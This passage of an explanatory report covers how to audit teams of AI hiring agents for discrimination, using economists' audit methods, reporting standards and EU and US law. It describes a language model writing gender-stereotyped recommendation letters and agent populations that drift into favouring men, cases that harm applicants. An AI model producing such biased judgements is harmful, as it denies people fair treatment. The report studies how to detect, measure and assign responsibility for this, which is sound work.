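Suppose men and women with identical qualifications apply for internships, and 60% of the men and 30% of the women get one. They then all apply to an employer that ignores sex and hires half of those with an internship and a fifth of those without.

| | Men | Women |
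|---|---|---|
| Hired after an internship | 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 | 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15 |
| Hired without one | 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08 | 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14 |
| Total hired | 0.38 | 0.29 |

Total discrimination is 0.09, and all of it is systemic. A correspondence audit of this employer would find no gap, but an audit of the internship would find a gap of 0.30. To find the effect on hiring, the auditor has to multiply that gap by how much an internship raises the chance of being hired, which is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30. The result is 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09.

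The employer could close the gap by hiring 33% of the women without an internship and 20% of the men without one. A correspondence audit would then report discrimination against men, even though equally qualified men and women would get jobs at the same rate.

The split can depend on the order of the calculation. Suppose the employer also penalises women slightly, hiring only 40% of women with an internship. The women's rate falls to 0.26, so the total gap is 0.12. Putting women's names on men's files gives a rate of 0.32, which splits the gap into 0.06 direct and 0.06 systemic. Putting men's names on women's files gives 0.29, which splits it into 0.03 direct and 0.09 systemic. Neither split is wrong, and Bohren and colleagues suggest that a researcher can average them. The average is the Shapley value for two players, the name and the file.

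### Choosing where to start

"Equally qualified" has to mean equal at some point in time, and the choice of that point matters. In a hypothetical example by Bohren and colleagues, three economists study whether doctors recommend cancer screening fairly. A nurse records each patient's history, and the doctor reads it.

One economist gives doctors identical notes about white and Black patients, and finds that the doctors recommend screening slightly less often for the white patients. Another has the patients describe identical histories to the nurse, and finds a slight bias against Black patients, because the nurse's notes make the white patients' histories sound more serious. A third compares patients who have cancer, and finds a much larger bias against Black patients, who know less about their relatives' illnesses because their families saw doctors less often.

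All three are right about what they measured. Each starts further back than the one before, so it counts more of the system as possible discrimination. Someone auditing a team of AI agents can likewise start from the note the last agent reads, the application as it arrived, or the applicant's real ability.

### The iterated audit

An iterated audit repeats the correspondence audit at successive decisions and lets the outcome of the earlier decision change the information available for the later one. Bohren and colleagues tried it in two experiments and report the figures in their October 2024 draft.

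The first involved entry-level jobs at American car-parts and car-sales companies. Researchers sent applications under distinctively white and Black names, some with no work experience and some with one previous job.

| | White names called back | Black names called back | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 25.6% | 13.2% | 12.4 points |
| One previous job | 31% | 27% | 4 points |

An ordinary audit of experienced applicants would find the 4-point gap but miss that fewer Black applicants would get the first job that gives them experience. To measure this, the researchers counted local vacancies and asked 107 hiring managers how often a callback leads to an offer. The managers reported 55% for applicants without experience and 71% for those with it.

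The effect depends on how many jobs there are to apply for. Multiplying the callback rate by 55% gives a white beginner about a 14% chance of an offer from each application, and a Black beginner about 7%. If employers decide independently, the chances of getting at least one offer are:

| Applications sent | White beginner | Black beginner | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 7% | 7 points |
| 8 | 70% | 45% | 25 points |
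| 50 | Nearly 100% | 98% | 2 points |

Hardly anyone gains experience when there is one vacancy, and nearly everyone does when there are fifty. In between, many white applicants have gained experience while many Black applicants haven't. The median area in the experiment had eight vacancies, and Bohren and colleagues estimate that direct discrimination there was only about half of total discrimination.

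That estimate is rough because the experiment used only 1,001 applications. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 250, and the 4-point gap among experienced applicants has a standard error of about 4 points. The direct part could therefore be close to zero or twice the estimate. The gap among beginners is much more certain.

The second experiment is closer to AI. Researchers gave a language model identical résumés under men's and women's names and had it write recommendation letters. It described one man as "self-driven" and "highly capable", and one woman as "diligent" with "strong communication skills". They then showed candidates to 296 hiring managers in three versions:

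- A: a man's name, with a letter written for a man
- B: a woman's name, with the same letter and only the name and pronouns changed
- C: a woman's name, with a letter written for a woman

| Comparison | What it measures | Gap in likelihood of hiring | Gap in expected wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | Total discrimination | 0.29 standard deviations | 0.31 standard deviations |
| A and B | Direct discrimination | Small, not significant | Small, not significant |
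| B and C | Systemic discrimination | 0.27 standard deviations | 0.43 standard deviations |

The managers treated men and women about equally when the letters matched, so nearly all of the gap came from the letters. For wages, the systemic part of the gap is larger than the total gap because managers offered slightly more to the women in version B than to the men in version A.

The researchers also scored the letters for qualities such as leadership and ability, but these scores explained almost none of the gap. An auditor who reads agents' messages and counts stereotyped words could therefore miss a difference that strongly affects the next reader. However, the managers were rating invented candidates, so no real hiring took place.

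### When the file tells the employer less

Discrimination can also leave one group with less informative files rather than worse ones. In an online experiment in the same draft, recruiters chose between workers after seeing their scores on a task and picked men 28 percentage points more often than women. Hiring managers then saw a worker's score only if the recruiter had picked that worker.

Among workers with high scores, managers hired men 24 percentage points more often, of which 15 points were direct discrimination and 9 systemic. Among workers with low scores, the systemic part was −4 points, which favours women but is too small to distinguish from zero. A missing score hurts strong candidates, who lose the chance to show a good result, and may help weak ones.

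Warning the next decision-maker about a bias may not correct it. In an earlier version of the paper, Bohren and colleagues (2022) had one set of people estimate workers' output from scores that were inflated for one group and lowered for the other. A second set saw only those estimates and then made their own. The second set's estimates differed between the groups by 0.95 tasks when they didn't know each worker's group, and by 1.04 tasks when they did, even though they also knew exactly how the scores were biased and earned money for accuracy.

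That version also includes an experiment with a counterpart to the neutral employer. Participants chose how many tasks to do for two companies. One openly paid members of group B less for the same work, while the other ignored group membership. Group B did less work as a result, and the neutral company ended up paying them 20% less. The two companies paid at the same time, so discrimination can have this effect without coming first, as long as people expect it.

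### Markets and AI populations compared

| | Studies of markets | Audits of AI populations |
|---|---|---|
| What the researcher can change | Names, applications and advertisements | Also models, prompts, memories, messages and connections |
| Can history start again? | No | Yes, with the right records and a model that still behaves the same |
| Independent observations | Often thousands of employers, but one market | One per run, often only a few dozen |
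| Access to decision rules | Inferred from a few replies each | Measurable in full for tiny tasks, sampled for the rest |
| Realism | Mostly real employers and platforms | Mostly simulations |
| Where the search leads | Usually to a biased decision somewhere | Sometimes to no single decision |

Economists can change what an employer sees, but they can't replace the employer's judgement with someone else's while keeping everything else the same. Researchers can routinely make that kind of replacement when they test AI agents.

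Braun and colleagues tested more than 9,000 vacancies, so they can say a lot about how employers treat names. But economists have only one American labour market to look at when they ask whether it would favour the same people if it developed again from the same beginnings. Forty runs of an AI population are a small sample for the first kind of question, but for the second they provide 40 observations where economists have one.

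Economists' studies are clearly more realistic than most AI experiments, which show what agents would do in a situation that an experimenter invented. The car-parts companies actually ignored more of the Black applicants, and Facebook showed the job ad to fewer women. But even the market studies don't measure the final harm, as Lambrecht and Tucker counted the ads that women didn't see but didn't measure the effect on their careers.

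### What each side could borrow

An AI audit could use the three versions from the recommendation-letter experiment almost unchanged. An audit that replaces a screening agent's notes on women with the notes it writes for the same applications under men's names already has version B, with the replacement notes, and version C, with the originals. Adding version A, with men's names and men's notes, also reveals direct discrimination by the deciding agent. If the approval rates for A, B and C are 60%, 58% and 48%, the deciding agent accounts for 2 percentage points of the gap and the notes for 10. The company should then start with the screening agent, although an audit of final decisions would point to the deciding agent.

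This takes three sets of runs, however many agents wrote something before the final decision. The auditor can move the starting point back one agent at a time to see where the gap first appears. An agent's memory of earlier cases needs more care, because it is part of the decision-maker, not the applicant's file. An auditor who wants to count bias from past cases as systemic has to let the two versions build separate memories from the start of the run.

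Economists could also use reruns wherever machines now make the decisions. Lambrecht and Tucker had to infer the effect of other advertisers' bids from Facebook's bid recommendations. A platform that keeps records of its bids could rerun a day's auctions with users' sex hidden from every bidder, and count how many women would then have seen the job ad. If the gap between men and women disappeared, the evidence that bidding caused it would be more than suggestive.

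Such a rerun would cover only the automatic part of the market. Shops might change their budgets if they couldn't target women, and there would be no data on whether real users would have clicked on ads they never saw. The rerun would also need the platform's cooperation. Replacing the people with AI agents would supply the missing data, but the result would again be a simulation.

### A bias with no biased decision behind it

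In Bohren and colleagues' framework, systemic discrimination always begins with direct discrimination somewhere in the system. For example, the internship or the recruiters favoured men, or the letter-writer described women differently. An investigator who traces the decisions back far enough should find the direct discrimination, provided the system under study includes the decision where it occurred. The job advertisement nearly fits this pattern, but the shops distinguished men from women for reasons that few people would call discrimination.

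Some collective biases also involve the equivalent of a biased decision. The Llama 3.1 agents, for example, return to M more readily than to Q after two failed matches.

A population of neutral hiring agents can instead come to favour men by chance. An economist who audits it afterwards will find direct discrimination, since the agents now choose John over an identical Jane. Working backwards, the economist will find earlier agents doing the same for weaker reasons, and a first agent that chose more or less at random. Rerunning the population from empty memories would show that the agents had no prejudice at the start.

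Bohren and colleagues describe a similar case from economic theory, a 1993 model by Coate and Loury in which two groups of workers begin with identical abilities. If one group expects employers to discriminate against it, its members have less reason to train. Employers then see fewer skilled workers in that group and expect less of it, which confirms what the workers expected. Employers do discriminate once they hold this belief, but nothing about the two groups determines which one ends up behind.

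## How should a finding be reported, and who has to answer for it?

A report on a collective bias should describe the population of agents and the test in enough detail for another auditor to repeat the work. It should also state the conditions under which the bias disappeared. Responsibility is harder to settle, because several companies may each have supplied a part that works as intended. The employer or lender that acts on the agents' decisions should probably answer to the people affected, even if other companies are better able to fix the problem. Current rules on bias audits and incident reports mostly deal with one system at a time.

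### What the report has to state

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard summary of an evaluation's context, called an audit card. The card covers who the auditors are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Auditors also have to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

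Existing reports leave much of this out. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems, giving each item 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The average score was 0.86. Reports did fairly well on what the auditors tested (1.25), but poorly on access and resources (0.35) and on how the auditors were chosen and paid (0.15). The scores measure disclosure, not quality, so a report that had not been reviewed could still score 2 on that item if it explained why.

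A report on a population audit should give the number of agents and the rule for which agents interact, because changing either can reverse a bias. It should also state the exact model version behind each agent, the bias measure with its sign, and the number of complete runs as well as the number of decisions.

An auditor who reports that each agent is neutral when tested alone has to state how large a bias they were willing to accept and whether the tests ruled out anything larger. If they name a cause, they have to state exactly what they changed, such as whether they deleted an agent or replaced its model.

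The system's owner may be able to adopt the conditions under which the bias vanished, and a second auditor can check whether it vanishes under them again. Staufer and colleagues suggest stating what would make a result out of date, such as further training of the model or a new setting. For a population of agents, adding one agent could make the result out of date.

### A model finding

Suppose an employer uses three agents to decide which applicants to interview. A screener writes a note on each application, an assessor compares it with the job's requirements, and a reviewer checks their work. The names and figures below are invented.

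| Item | Finding |
|---|---|
| Result | The system approved 52% of applications under men's names and 40% under women's names, a gap of 12 percentage points (95% interval 10.6 to 13.4). Men were ahead in 177 of 200 runs. |
| Population | Three agents, all on Model X, version of 3 October 2026, temperature 0.7 |
| Interaction | Every agent reads the others' messages for two rounds, then the majority decides. Agents remember the last ten applications and start each run with empty memories. |
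| Cases | 400 invented applications per run. A program assigned men's names to a random half and women's names to the rest, afresh for each run. |
| Measure | Men's approval rate minus women's, calculated once per run. It varied between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points. |
| Each agent alone | Gaps of 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0 points in 200 runs each, with approval rates of about 46%. All three 90% intervals lie within the margin of 2 points either way, which the auditor set beforehand. |
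| Voting without discussion | Gap of 4 points in 200 runs (95% interval 3.3 to 4.7) |
| Test of a cause | The auditor replaced the screener's notes on women with notes it wrote for the same applications under men's names, changing the names and pronouns back. The gap fell to 5 points in 200 runs, a drop of 7 (95% interval 5 to 9). |
| Where the bias vanished | With Model Y behind all three agents, the gap was 0.5 points in 200 runs (90% interval −0.7 to 1.7). The system agreed with human recruiters on 81% of applications, compared with 82% before. |
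| Limits | The audit did not cover real applicants, ethnicity or runs of more than 400 applications. |
| Access and review | The employer chose and paid the auditor, who had all the prompts and logs. A second auditor checked the calculations. |
| Repeat the audit if | The model, a prompt, the voting rule, the memory length or the number of agents changes |

Discussion adds 8 points to the gap, and replacing the notes removes 7. These effects overlap because the agents read the notes during the discussion, so their sum, 15 points, is more than the whole gap.

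### Wordings that mislead

"Agent 3 caused 40% of the bias" suggests that removing agent 3 would remove 40% of the bias. Suppose three agents together show a gap of 10 points. The gap is 8 points without agent 3, still 10 if only agent 1 or only agent 2 is removed, and zero for any agent alone. Agent 3's Shapley value is then 4 points, or 40% of the gap, but removing it lowers the gap by only 2 points. "Without agent 3, the gap fell from 10 points to 8 in 200 runs" would be clearer. The report can also give the Shapley value if it explains the calculation.

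A report on the system in the model finding could truthfully say "All components passed", even though the system favours men by 12 points. *Corrupting Ties* describes a similar risk when one AI tool screens résumés and a recruiter then uses a second tool to assess the candidates. If nobody has tested the agents together, the report should say so in the same sentence that says each agent passed.

"No bias found" could mean that the system is fair or that the audit was too small. Suppose the gap varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the auditor does 40 runs. The usual 5% significance test would miss a true gap of 3 points about half the time. A better wording would be "The average gap was 1 point in favour of men, with a 95% interval from −2 to 4." A reader can then see that the audit hasn't ruled out a gap above the 2-point margin.

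### Who should answer when no component is at fault?

Suppose one company developed the model, a second built the hiring system, and an employer uses that system. A fourth company runs an online job marketplace where the system deals with applicants' own agents. Each of the four can say the others are responsible for the bias.

A population's bias often depends on how the model responds to particular histories, and only the model's developer can retrain the model. But the developer can't test every population its customers might build. It seems reasonable to expect developers to publish the biases they know about, but not to guarantee how every population will behave.

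The builder had the best chance to prevent the bias in the model finding, because it chose the roles, the prompts, the voting rule and who reads whose messages, and could have run the whole team before selling it. The case against the builder is stronger if the employer later added an agent or lengthened the agents' memories. EU law already shifts some responsibility towards builders. As A&amp;O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains, when another provider modifies or integrates a high-risk system, the original provider is no longer legally its provider, but must still supply documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing.

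The employer chose to act on the system's decisions and can stop doing so. It also benefits from the system and is the only one of the four that the applicant applied to. But it may have bought the system after being assured that every agent had passed, without having access to the prompts. A small employer might also not notice the bias. With 15 male and 15 female applicants a year, chance alone makes the gap vary by about 18 points, which would easily hide a real gap of 12 points.

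The marketplace may be the only company that can see all the interactions and change who meets whom. But it hires nobody, may not know applicants' sex, and would have to read private negotiations to look for bias. On the open internet there may be no operator at all. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, focuses on systems that cross organisational boundaries because no single actor can see the whole system. Reid and colleagues conclude that some risks from interacting agents are no existing actor's responsibility.

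One company can answer to the applicant while another repairs the system. If the employer answers to her, she doesn't have to work out which companies' products interacted badly. The employer can use its contract to make the builder test the team of agents and share the cost of any harm. This works less well when the other agents belong to parties the employer has no contract with. In those cases, the marketplace has the strongest reason to monitor outcomes.

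A company that lets agents learn from one another's decisions can foresee that they might settle on a bias, and can check for one, even if chance, rather than anyone's choice, determined which group would lose.

Srinivasan (2026) argues that liability law doesn't yet fit arrangements like this because it assumes a single chain from developer to deployer to user. She wants policymakers to require traceability before courts have to improvise. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. But it doesn't determine how four companies should share the blame.

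### Bias audits that test one tool

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an automated hiring tool to have had an independent bias audit within the year before an employer uses it. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. Under the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, though the city's law sets no pass mark.

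In the model finding, the team's ratio is 40/52, or 0.77. Each agent alone has a ratio of at least 0.97. An audit of the whole team would therefore raise a warning, while three separate audits would find almost nothing.

What gets audited depends on what counts as the tool. The law covers computational processes that produce a score, classification or recommendation, which could describe the team or any of its agents. An employer that buys one complete system has good reason to audit it as a whole. An employer that buys three agents from three companies could receive three separate audits that each find no bias, even if the agents are biased as a team. *Corrupting Ties* also cites earlier research on how audits of hiring tools may poorly reflect the way employers use them.

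### Incident reports in the EU

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, which include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* doesn't postpone this duty, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify hiring and credit systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so providers of hiring systems probably have nothing to report under Article 73 yet. Employers must still obey the EU's older equality laws, which prohibit unjustified indirect discrimination even when it is unintended.

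The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would cover some collective biases. It lists a recruitment system that excludes people by ethnicity or gender as a reportable case. But it limits reporting to infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, and it isn't clear whether a 12-point gap at one employer would qualify.

The draft also counts indirect causes, such as an AI system misreading a scan and so misleading a doctor. An agent that misleads another agent could arguably count too.

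The draft works less well for agents that can stand in for one another. It treats an incident as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. In the earlier team of three, the bias is 0.3 whenever at least two members are present. If three companies each supply one agent, removing any one agent leaves the bias at 0.3, so each company could say that its agent wasn't the cause. If one company supplies the same three agents as a single system, the harm is the same, but removing that system removes the bias, so the company may have to report it.

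In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object mainly that the draft assumes one system and one occurrence. They want it to recognise explicitly that interaction between systems can produce unexpected behaviour, and that harm can build up over many events. The Commission could use wording from a footnote in the draft, which quotes an OECD definition of an incident that covers "one or more AI systems", while the Act's own definition refers to one.

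Fernández Ashman and colleagues also point out that the draft offers no structured way for users, researchers or campaign groups to report an incident. An outside auditor can still tell the provider. That could start the provider's reporting period, which is normally 15 days from when it becomes aware of a serious incident. Under the draft, an employer that identifies a serious incident would have to inform the provider within 24 hours.

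Before telling the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. Agents with memories change as they work, so the provider should save a copy of every agent's memory straight away.

### Discrimination law in the United States

Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an employment practice that looks neutral can be illegal if it disadvantages one sex or ethnic group, even if nobody intended it to. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, sets out the steps in such a case, known as a disparate impact case. The applicant first identifies a particular practice that causes the disparity. The employer then has to show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer shows this, the applicant can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative.

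A particular practice is hard to identify when the bias arises between agents. Under an exception in Title VII, 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(k)(1)(B)(i), a court may treat the employer's whole decision process as one practice if the applicant can show that its parts can't be separated for analysis.

This exception seems to suit a team of agents, but a careful audit could undermine the argument. The employer could say that the auditor did separate the parts, and that each agent alone stayed within 2 points. The applicant could reply that she objects to the discussion as a practice, because it raised the gap from 4 points to 12. She could also propose Model Y as the alternative, since it nearly closed the gap and agreed with recruiters almost as often. A court could accept or reject the exception, so an auditor should test the interaction as well as the agents.

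The statute remains in force, but the federal government has largely stopped enforcing this part of it. After an executive order in April 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) directed its staff to stop investigating disparate-impact charges by 30 September. The National Law Review reports that the agency also told staff to close pending charges based only on disparate impact and send notices telling people of their right to sue. According to DCI Consulting's *EEOC Revises National Enforcement Plan*, the agency will not start or continue lawsuits on that basis alone under its revised plan.

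In June 2026 the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) reports that the opinion also calls for stricter proof that a specific policy caused a specific disparity and that an equally effective alternative exists. Stricter proof would make collective bias harder to challenge, but the opinion doesn't bind Congress or the courts. The EEOC also plans to repeal much of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. Ogletree Deakins reports that the government's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027.

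Applicants can still sue, and state and local agencies can still enforce their own laws. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) describes an opening for private lawsuits over electronic hiring tools. Burrows, who chaired the EEOC before the change in policy, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that existing civil rights law is one of the few ways to hold employers accountable for automated hiring until Congress passes new laws.

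Statistics on unequal outcomes can also serve as evidence of intentional discrimination, which the EEOC still pursues. An employer that reads the model finding and keeps using the system unchanged may have more trouble convincing a court that it did not intend to discriminate. Ogletree Deakins therefore advises employers to keep such analyses confidential by having lawyers direct them. An employer that follows this advice can still fix the bias, but other auditors may never be able to check the finding.
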